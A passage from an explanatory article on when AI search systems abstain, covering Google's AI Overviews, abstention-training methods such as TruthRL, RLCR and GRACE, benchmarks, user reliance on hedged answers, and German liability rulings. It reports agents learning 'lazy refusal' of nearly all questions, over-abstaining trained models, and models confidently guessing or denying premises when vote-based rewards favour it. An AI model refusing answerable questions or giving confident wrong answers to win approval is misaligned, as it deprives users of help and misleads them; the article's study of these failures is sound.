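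Rehman and Yeh ran Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, 55.6% to 76.0% of unfiltered answers contained only supported claims. Filtering with a 95% target raised the share to 95.8–97.2%.

It did so mainly by deleting text. Only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims survived, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers kept any claim. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains nothing false. In the combination where only 9.7% of answers kept a claim, at least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, which is at least 29% of the answers that still had content for a user to see.

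The small calibration set is part of the trouble, because it forces such a strict threshold. The score also measures resemblance instead of support, so the false closing date might score highly. "The Harnby ferry stopped in 1962" closely resembles both the question and the page about the bridge. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration labels are correct, but the same small model wrote the claims and judged them. A checker that measured support might save many more claims.

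### Keeping the answer off the page

A search engine can always show ordinary links instead of an answer. Google did this before AI Overviews existed, when it cut back on featured snippets, the boxes that quote a web page above the other results. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had returned a snippet with the date of Lincoln's assassination. In 2022, Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises like this one and showed 40% fewer snippets for such searches.

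Google also began checking whether the highlighted words in a snippet agreed with other high-quality sources. It extended a notice from fast-moving news to any search where its systems lacked confidence in the results as a whole. The notice read "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search".

That notice matters for the providers' explanation because it shows that a search engine can detect some data voids before anyone complains. Two years before the rocks answer, Google could already estimate that a set of results was poor, and it was willing to tell users so. The estimate may miss many voids, and Google's 2024 account of the rocks answer doesn't mention it. But a system could at least withhold the overview whenever the notice appeared.

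In 2024, besides its repairs for nonsense and satire, Google restricted overviews for types of query where they had not proved helpful and added restrictions on health searches. It said that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, and that it looks for changes that help with broad sets of queries rather than just fixing queries one by one.

Google's removals of health overviews in January 2026 look more like individual fixes. After the Guardian reported misleading medical advice, Google removed the overviews for two searches about the normal range for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). The overviews had given ranges without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google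 removed them only for specific phrases, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce an overview.

Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when overviews lack context or break its policies. Doctors have written plenty about liver tests, so the topic is not a data void. The case shows that banning particular phrases achieves little when people can word a question in many ways. In September 2026, Google still showed an overview for nearly every health question in Agnoli and colleagues' audit.

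Google's help page from November 2026, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, gives a more general rule. It says Google's systems "are designed to not show an AI-generated response" that could pose safety risks, violate policies or "lack reliable consensus". The systems also check the response against web results, data feeds and Google's own database of facts before showing it. In principle, this would stop an answer that rests on one doubtful page.

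The rule may be narrower than it sounds, and may not cover a question about a village museum. It appears in a passage about the higher bar for sensitive topics, and its examples are subjects that affect people's health or money and breaking news with little coverage. The page also mentions limiting responses "where there may be a lack of high quality information", but as one of the steps Google takes after someone has identified an error. According to Search Engine Journal, the page states the conditions explicitly but doesn't change how Google's AI search ranks sensitive topics.

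Six weeks earlier, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) had reported that Google often shows an overview when it can't match a search to any web page. For a string of random letters, Google replied that the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" and offered to help with another question. That overview made no factual claim, so it was a reasonable way to abstain. In a second example, Google tried to answer the mistyped search. Schwartz gives no count of these cases, and he thinks Google had been doing this for some time.

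If no page matches a search, there can't be a reliable consensus. A rule that covered every topic would have replaced the second overview with a statement that the search had found nothing. So either the rule covers only sensitive topics, or Google wasn't applying it consistently in October.

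## Training models to abstain

Google's checks and the other methods described so far leave the model unchanged. Training can make a model decline to answer more often, but the usual training for reasoning seems to make it decline less often.

### What ordinary training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse by 24% on average. It did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning models are trained on most.

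The usual reward, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, can discourage abstention but never directly encourage it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. If two of four responses are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.5, so training discourages the wrong answer and the abstention equally. If none of the four is correct, all score 0 and training on them teaches the model nothing. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention fell almost to zero soon after training with such a reward began.

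Models that guess may still detect that a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a question is solvable but often don't indicate this in their answers.

Thakur and colleagues partially retested this on newer models with their Minecraft questions. Thirteen of their models can run with extended reasoning on or off, so they could measure the effect of the reasoning itself, though not of the training behind it. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models and increased it in none. Where models stopped abstaining, they mostly denied the question's premise instead, for example by claiming that copper horse armor isn't in the game. The result changes if these premise denials count as abstentions.

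With retrieval, the effect varied by model. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which six of the models correctly abstained.

| Model | No retrieval, reasoning off | No retrieval, reasoning on | Five passages, reasoning off | Five passages, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3% | 15.6% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
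| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |

Reasoning helped the three Qwen3 models when they were given passages. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain less often, both on answerable questions and on questions it should have declined. When given passages, Gemini attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions without reasoning and 96.0% with it.

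When the models were given five passages, neither release date (across all 27 models in the study) nor size (across the 20 open-weight ones) predicted correct abstention. The larger open-weight models did answer more accurately, so improving accuracy doesn't seem to improve abstention.

### Teaching by example

The early remedies used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, first tests a model on questions with known answers. It then trains the model to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on those it got wrong. According to *TIAR* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way abstained on 95.7% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on only 45.6% of questions it should have declined because of a false premise.

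Trust-Align, a 2025 training method for RAG, gives a model pairs of responses and trains it to favour the one the documents support better. In Thakur and colleagues' test, its 3-billion-parameter version correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, abstained on almost as many unanswerable questions (87.7%) and attempted nearly twice as many answerable ones.

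Badly chosen examples can also teach a model to refuse for the wrong reason. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an obvious way to build a training set, pairing half the questions with passages that contain the answer and the other half with random passages that don't. The random passages are often about something else, so the model can get every example right just by checking the topic. It would then decline to answer the Harnby question from pages about another village, but would still answer from the three Harnby pages that don't give the date.

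### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention directly. *TruthRL* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the earlier threshold rule with t = 0.5, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

The same four responses, two correct, one wrong and one "I don't know", now have an average score of 0.25. The abstention falls 0.25 below the average and the wrong answer 1.25 below, so training discourages the wrong answer much more strongly. If the group instead has two wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is −0.5 and training makes abstention more likely. *TruthRL* reports that, during training, abstention rose in groups where this reward favoured it and fell in groups that contained a correct answer.

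*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, trains models to state how confident they are instead. Its method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward as

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer,
- −q² for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right about the Harnby ferry. If it states a confidence of 1, its expected reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. If it states 0.3, its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09, the highest possible. In general, the best stated confidence, q, equals the model's true chance of being right, p, and gives an expected reward of p².

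Since p² is never negative, a guess with an honest confidence score never does worse than abstaining. RLCR therefore doesn't teach the model to abstain, but it does produce a confidence score that a search product can compare with a threshold. The provider can set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia without retraining the model.

The squared penalty also ensures that a model can't earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. A logarithmic penalty likewise favours honest confidence, but doesn't ensure this. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0.

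*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of questions while accuracy stayed strong, but that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Search agents that learn to refuse everything

The threshold rule assumes that the model can already do the task. A search agent must also learn to search, and a reward for refusing can stop it from learning. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for questions that require several facts. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for a refusal.

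In theory, the agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is greater than r. With r at just 0.05, it should almost always try. Instead, an agent that started training without example searches ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions, which Zhang and colleagues call "lazy refusal". Refusing takes no skill and always earns a reward, while the agent's early searches probably rarely led to a correct answer.

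*TruthRL*'s reward could have the same problem with a beginner. Adding 1 to its three scores and halving them gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which is Zhang and colleagues' scheme with r = 0.5. This rescaling doesn't affect training that subtracts the group's average from each response's score and divides by the spread.

Agents that first learned from 5,000 example searches did not collapse. For these, Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that varies with the question:

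reward for refusing = 1 − p^γ,

where p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right (counted as at least 5%), and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, refusing earns 0.21 on a question that the earlier version got right 30% of the time and 0.45 on one it almost never got right. The reward drops if the agent refuses too many questions in a batch and rises if it refuses too few.

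The table gives results averaged over three datasets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| Varies by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Varies by question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

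With the varying reward and γ at 0.2, the agent lost about 2 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 16 wrong ones. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it avoided about as many wrong answers but lost 6 correct ones. The varying reward's advantage mostly disappears at more cautious settings. If each wrong answer subtracted 1 point, the agent would score about 30 with either a fixed reward of 0.6 or the varying reward with γ at 1.

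Adding unanswerable questions to the training set without rewarding refusal had unpredictable effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had seen example searches refused 1.8%.

Zhang and colleagues vary the reward according to how hard a question was for an earlier agent, regardless of what the new search finds. An agent could learn that it usually gets questions about small villages wrong, and refuse to answer one even when it has found the right page. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about minority cultures and less common languages, where models tend to perform worse and might therefore refuse more often.

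### How GRACE trains a model to judge its evidence

GRACE rewards the model for judging the passages themselves. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 training questions from HotpotQA and 2,593 from QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. People had already marked the passages that support each answer and the key sentences in those passages.

The first step is to collect passages for each question in five ways. Method one supplies the marked passages directly. Method two searches with BM25, a word-matching formula, and method three uses an embedding model, which compares the meanings of texts. Method four reorders the embedding model's results with a reranker, and method five picks passages at random. The irrelevant passages therefore range from nearly relevant to unrelated.

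For each method, the software then splits the questions at random into two halves. In one half, the context must be sufficient, so any supporting passage the search missed replaces the lowest-ranked result. In the other half, the software removes every supporting passage and fills the gap with distractors. The number of passages stays the same, and the remaining ones keep their order. Because the split is different for each method, the same question can appear once with sufficient context and once without, so the model can't learn which questions to refuse from their wording alone.

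During training, GRACE requires the model to begin its response by either quoting the evidence or signaling that the evidence is insufficient and turning to its own knowledge. A model that abstains in this way may still give a tentative answer with a warning.

The program scores each response in stages:

1. A response in the wrong format scores 0. One in the right format earns 0.5 and moves on.
2. If the model misjudged whether the context was sufficient, scoring stops at 0.5. A correct judgement adds 1 point.
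3. If the context was sufficient, the response earns more according to how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the reference texts. A tentative answer from memory earns nothing extra.

If the model quoted the page about the bridge as evidence for when the Harnby ferry stopped, it would score 0.5, even if it gave the right year. It would score 1.5 for signalling that the pages were insufficient.

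The extra points in the third stage favour answering. Let s be the chance that the context is sufficient and c the average number of points for content. Quoting evidence is worth 0.5 + s(1 + c), while signalling insufficient evidence is worth 0.5 + (1 − s). Quoting therefore pays when

s > 1/(2 + c).

If c is 1, the model should treat the context as sufficient whenever it estimates the probability of sufficiency to be above one-third. A provider that wants more caution could raise the reward for correct abstention.

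### What GRACE gained

The main test gave each model three passages found by the embedding model. In 204 of 500 HotpotQA questions and 251 of 1,451 QASPER questions, the search missed the supporting evidence. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when they had the evidence and abstained when they didn't, as judged by another language model. ARENA is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that doesn't reward abstention.

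| Model | HotpotQA: correct with evidence | HotpotQA: abstained without it | QASPER: correct with evidence | QASPER: abstained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
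| DeepSeek-chat, no extra training | 68.9% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% |

GRACE had the best balance on both datasets. On QASPER, abstention rose by almost 33 percentage points, while correct answers fell by about 5 points. On HotpotQA, abstention rose much less, by about 11 questions out of 204, and Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance. They emphasise that exact matches with the reference answers there rose from 17.6% to 65.2%, but based on the other judge's scores, most of that increase seems to have come from better formatting.

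The supervised version used the same contexts but learned a fixed sentence for refusals, and on HotpotQA it abstained less often than the untrained model. Results also depend on the starting model. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was extremely cautious on HotpotQA, abstaining on 89.2% of questions without evidence and answering only 27.4% correctly with it. GRACE raised its accuracy with evidence to 88.9% but lowered its abstention rate without evidence to 44.6%, so it guessed more often when evidence was missing.

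When Zhao and colleagues used the naive training set, in which irrelevant passages are easy to spot, abstention on HotpotQA fell from 66.2% to 59.8%. The quality of the quoted evidence fell more sharply, from 70.4 to 45.4 on a 100-point measure of word overlap.

The study also tested search agents, including Search-R1, in a single step, and counted a request for another search as an abstention. Search-R1 requested another search on 47.6% of the HotpotQA questions without evidence. Yet in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, where it could keep searching, it almost never declined to answer. The agent seems to have often detected that it needed more evidence but never learned to stop searching and decline to answer.

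### Do the gains last outside the training set?

The most common side effect is over-abstention. Thakur and colleagues tested two sizes of Trust-Align along with *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses supervised training and then reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse first, then either identify the missing information or ask a clarifying question. That format would be useful in a search product. All three models abstained more than the ones they were built from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. None clearly struck a better balance than general-purpose models already had. The training made them more cautious but not noticeably better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

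GRACE carried over to a new retriever. With an embedding model that hadn't supplied any of its training passages, it answered 93.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly when it had the evidence and abstained on 64.7% when it didn't. A model trained on the retrieved passages without the swaps and removals did worse than GRACE with that retriever, though slightly better with a familiar one.

The improvement in abstention did not carry over to new subjects. After training on QASPER alone, the model abstained on 59.3% of HotpotQA questions without evidence, slightly less than the untrained model's 60.8%. With two other retrieval methods, it did about 3 points better than the untrained model with one and 5 points worse with the other. Zhao and colleagues describe the transfer as successful because overall accuracy remained just above the untrained model's, at 78.0% compared with 77.8%. But losing the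 improvement in abstention is a serious limitation for a search engine, which covers every subject.

This training also offers little protection from false pages. GRACE's contexts either include the supporting passage or leave it out, and never replace it with a false version. If the day-trip website gives 1947 as the year the Harnby museum opened, the page contains an answer, and the training encourages the model to quote it. Setiawan's edited passages would probably fool the model in the same way. Training for sufficiency might make this problem worse, because it teaches the model to rely on any passage that answers the question.

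A developer could add false pages to the training set and reward the model for declining to rely on them. Schuster and colleagues used training to reduce the influence of repeated claims, which suggests that models can learn to treat weak evidence differently. It would be hard to choose examples that teach a model to judge sources rather than just recognise the style of the planted pages.

### Frontier models without search

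The leading commercial models have become much better at abstaining instead of guessing, at least when they answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The top score rose to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 on a revised set of questions, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

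Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. That rate and its net score imply it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies it got about 22% wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
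|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable would rank first on accuracy alone, but even a moderate penalty for errors puts Carbon well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a more extreme case in April, with the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so about 37% of its answers must have been wrong. The comparison with Carbon is inexact because GPT-5.5 was tested on an older question set, but the two models had similar accuracy and very different error rates. Developers can evidently build a model that answers many questions correctly and still declines often.

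Gemini 4 Carbon declined some questions and was right on more than 90% of those it fully answered. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) overlooks the declined questions when it takes Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, at 4%, although the article's headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

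A low hallucination rate alone means little, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The test also can't measure over-abstention, because it doesn't show whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. The November results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, two newer models that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

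Developers also report progress in their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, says that hallucination is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that the company tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, separately for factual hallucinations and for hallucinations about the user's input. The second test is more relevant to search products because the retrieved pages are part of the input.

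### Frontier models with search

How well a model scores when answering from memory is a poor predictor of how it will behave after a search. Opus 5.5 had the second-highest net score on Artificial Analysis' test, but in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment with failed searches, it almost never declined to answer and was wrong about as often as it was right. The experiment's questions covered facts from Wikipedia, so the model may have had more reason to trust its memory.

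Retrieval can also make models more likely to abstain. On Thakur and colleagues' unanswerable questions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained 3.7% of the time without retrieval and 71.3% with five passages. GPT-5 mini's rate rose from 43.0% to 70.3%. Pages that covered the subject but lacked the answer seem to have helped these models detect that it was missing.

Google's AI Mode runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen by default, so Carbon's score doesn't show how often Google's search should decline to answer. A useful test would ask Hydrogen the same questions with no pages, sufficient pages, insufficient pages and false pages, and count correct answers, errors and abstentions in each case.

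## How users respond to uncertain answers, and what providers gain by answering

Even if a model could abstain reliably, its provider would still have to decide how often it should. Telling users that an answer is uncertain helps only if they act on the warning, and a product that often declines to answer may lose users to one that always answers.

### How wording changes reliance

In a 2024 paper named after the phrase "I'm not sure, but...", Kim, Liao and colleagues examined how a model's stated uncertainty affects trust and reliance, meaning whether people go along with an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives figures for reliance on answers introduced by particular phrases, including these:

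| Words before the answer | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People hardly ever relied on answers that came with "I'm not sure", but they relied on answers that began "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although that phrase gives no level of confidence. This suggests that people often rely on a model's answers by default when it leaves out its doubts.

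Small differences between phrases are less reliable, because all the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The phrases with the lowest figures also contain "maybe", so the admission of doubt may not be the only reason those figures are low.

Lower reliance is useful only if it falls mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and people rely on 68% of plain answers and 4% of doubtful ones. The system could express doubt about nothing, about everything, or about 25 answers that include 15 of the 20 wrong ones:

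| Where the system expresses doubt | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54 | 14 |
| On every answer | 3 | 1 |
| On 25 answers, 15 of them wrong | 48 | 4 |

Doubting only some answers prevents about 10 mistakes but loses about 6 correct answers. Doubting every answer prevents a few more mistakes but makes the system nearly useless. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it matches only partly.

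### What people vote for

Providers also have to consider which answers people prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 AI search models between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Visitors to a public website typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the one they preferred.

The team analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into scores. In simplified form, with one feature, it is

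log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (A's lead on the feature).

A positive β means answers with more of the feature tend to win. The β for length was 0.334, though only 0.156 for simple factual questions. The β for the number of citations was 0.209.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same association with votes (β = 0.285 and 0.273). Between two equally strong models, a lead of one unit on the team's normalised scale for either kind of citation would win about 57% of votes. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking the cited pages.

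Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more useful advice, which may be what voters liked. The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged a sample of 100, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited social media and community platforms such as Substack, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Some of these preferences were sensible. For one question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. But a system that learned from such votes to favour social media in general would draw on the kind of page that Google's glue recipe came from.

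### How such votes could reward guessing

Suppose someone asks an obscure question and sees a guess with links beside an honest "I couldn't find this". The guess has a probability p of being right. If it is wrong, the person notices with probability d. Suppose also that 80% of people prefer a guess that looks right to an abstention, and 10% still prefer the guess after noticing that it is wrong. The guess then wins a share of

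0.8 × [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)] + 0.1 × (1 − p)d

of the votes. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.25, that comes to 66%, even though the guess is wrong four times out of five. Abstaining would win a majority only if people noticed more than about 54% of the wrong guesses, which is unlikely, since someone who asks an obscure question rarely knows the answer.

A reward model trained on these votes would learn to score the guess higher, much as accuracy benchmarks do. A product test that kept whichever version got more approval would also favor guesses. This incentive may partly explain why non-responses disappeared from NewsGuard's audits. The Search Arena votes don't show that any provider trains its search product this way.

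A provider that does use votes could weaken the effect by raising d, for example by showing raters the correct answer or making them open the cited pages before they vote.

### Three replies to one health question

The choice isn't only between a guess and a refusal. Suppose someone takes a blood thinner and asks whether it is safe to drink tea made from harrowroot, an invented herb. The search finds two relevant pages. A shop that sells the tea calls it safe with all medicines, and a laboratory study reports that harrowroot extract slowed clotting in a test tube. The system could reply in any of these ways:

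| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't answer that. Please ask a doctor." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's safe." |
| Account of the evidence | "I found no study of people who took both. A shop that sells the tea calls it safe but gives no evidence. One laboratory study found that the herb slowed clotting, which could add to the effect of your medicine. Ask a pharmacist before you drink it." |

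The refusal contains no false claim, but it leaves out the clotting study, the one finding that might make the person careful. The Search Arena results suggest that it would also do badly in a vote, because it is short and cites nothing. This is an extrapolation, since the coefficients describe answers in general, not refusals.

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports a reliance rate of 0% for the hedged answer's opening words, so most people would probably ignore the answer, and it would work much like a refusal. But if the model wrote "It's most likely safe" from the same two pages, most people would probably rely on it, judging by the paper's figures. The hedged answer also leans towards "safe" because a shop says so, and doesn't tell the reader where the doubt comes from.

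A reply that describes the evidence is longer and can include links, so it might compete for users' votes while still acknowledging the gap. If people reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, links alone wouldn't show them how good the sources are, so the system has to state in the text that the shop offers no evidence. Neither set of figures comes from a direct test of such a reply, so its advantage is a prediction that a user experiment would have to confirm.

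This reply is also the hardest for the model to give, because it has to judge its sources and describe its own search correctly. "I found no study" is still true if the search missed one, but "there is no evidence of a risk" would be a premise denial like those Thakur and colleagues found in answers about copper horse armor.

### The case against frequent abstention

When a system abstains because the evidence is incomplete, users lose information that can still be useful. The main weakness of the overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' health audit was missing content, and a refusal would have left out the rest as well.

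Whether abstaining protects users also depends on what they read next, which may be worse than the withheld answer. In NPR and NewsGuard's test, ordinary search results did worse than chatbots but better than AI summaries, so sending users to those results could have harmed people who had asked a chatbot but might have helped people who would otherwise have read a summary.

A provider might try to avoid both problems by answering everything under a general warning that AI can make mistakes, but people have good reason to ignore a warning that doesn't help them tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry the warning, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as without it. If the system instead put the warning on 20 answers, 8 of them wrong, those would have a 40% chance of being wrong and the rest 2.5%. People also learn to skip a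 warning they see too often, which would make it less effective on the answers where it matters.

These arguments count against refusals and blanket warnings, but they are much weaker against a partial answer that reports the clotting study and states what is missing.

### German courts and the provider's own words

Google has argued in its legal defence that people generally know AI makes mistakes. A regional court in Munich rejected that defence on 28 May 2026 in a case brought by two publishers (LG München I, 2026). In January, Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's brand with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers.

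The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that a search engine operator has to act on ordinary results only once it learns of an obvious violation, because it can't vet every page and people couldn't use the web without search. The Munich court found that neither reason applies to an AI overview. Google's AI writes a new text with its own structure, Google can compare that text with the pages behind it, and people can search without the overview. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious business. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly liable.

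Google argued that people could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a chance to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It compared users to newspaper readers who see only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

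The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a Google statement that overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". The publishers' case does not fit that description well. The web had accurate pages about a dubious business, but the overview attributed their contents to the wrong company, so improving the pages was not the obvious remedy.

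Google announced an appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026). But no higher court ruled on the case. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that it was settled out of court.

A regional court in Aachen has since taken the same approach to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a doctor learned in August that a search for his name and the German word for being suspended from work produced a detailed story about his suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases. All of it concerned another former professor. The search consultant Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of mix-up "entity conflation". The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would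 take no action. According to Xataka, the court issued its order without hearing Google first, and Google can still appeal.

Other courts have drawn the line in different places:

- In Hamburg, a regional court barred an overview that invented harsh customer criticism of a company. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), which dates the order to September 2025, reports that the court attributed the text to Google but didn't hold it liable for every slip. Google has to react once someone shows specifically that a claim is false.
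- LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, heard a perfume company's complaint about AI-generated content on imitation scents. It saw overviews as another form of search result, with only limited liability for Google, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.
- The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 against a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had called its two managing directors specialists in plastic surgery, a title they didn't hold. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's replies as the clinic's own conduct. The judgment was not yet final in June, as Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, notes.

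The Berlin case was about trademarks and competition, not a false accusation. The law firm SKW Schwarz argues that the Berlin ruling doesn't necessarily contradict the Munich one, because both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or an independent statement.

### What the rulings do to the cost of a wrong answer

In terms of the threshold rule, the rulings raise the penalty only for false and damaging claims about an identifiable person or company. The Munich and Aachen orders set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each breach, not for the original mistake. A provider can still avoid most of the expense by correcting an answer as soon as someone complains, so it has a stronger reason to handle complaints well than to abstain in advance. Correcting one answer may not be enough, though, because the doctor in Aachen found similar texts when he searched with other words.

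For most questions that run into a data void, providers face almost no penalty for a wrong answer. Nobody will sue over a wrong closing date for the Harnby ferry, and someone who drinks harrowroot tea on bad advice would need to bring a different kind of claim from the ones these courts decided.

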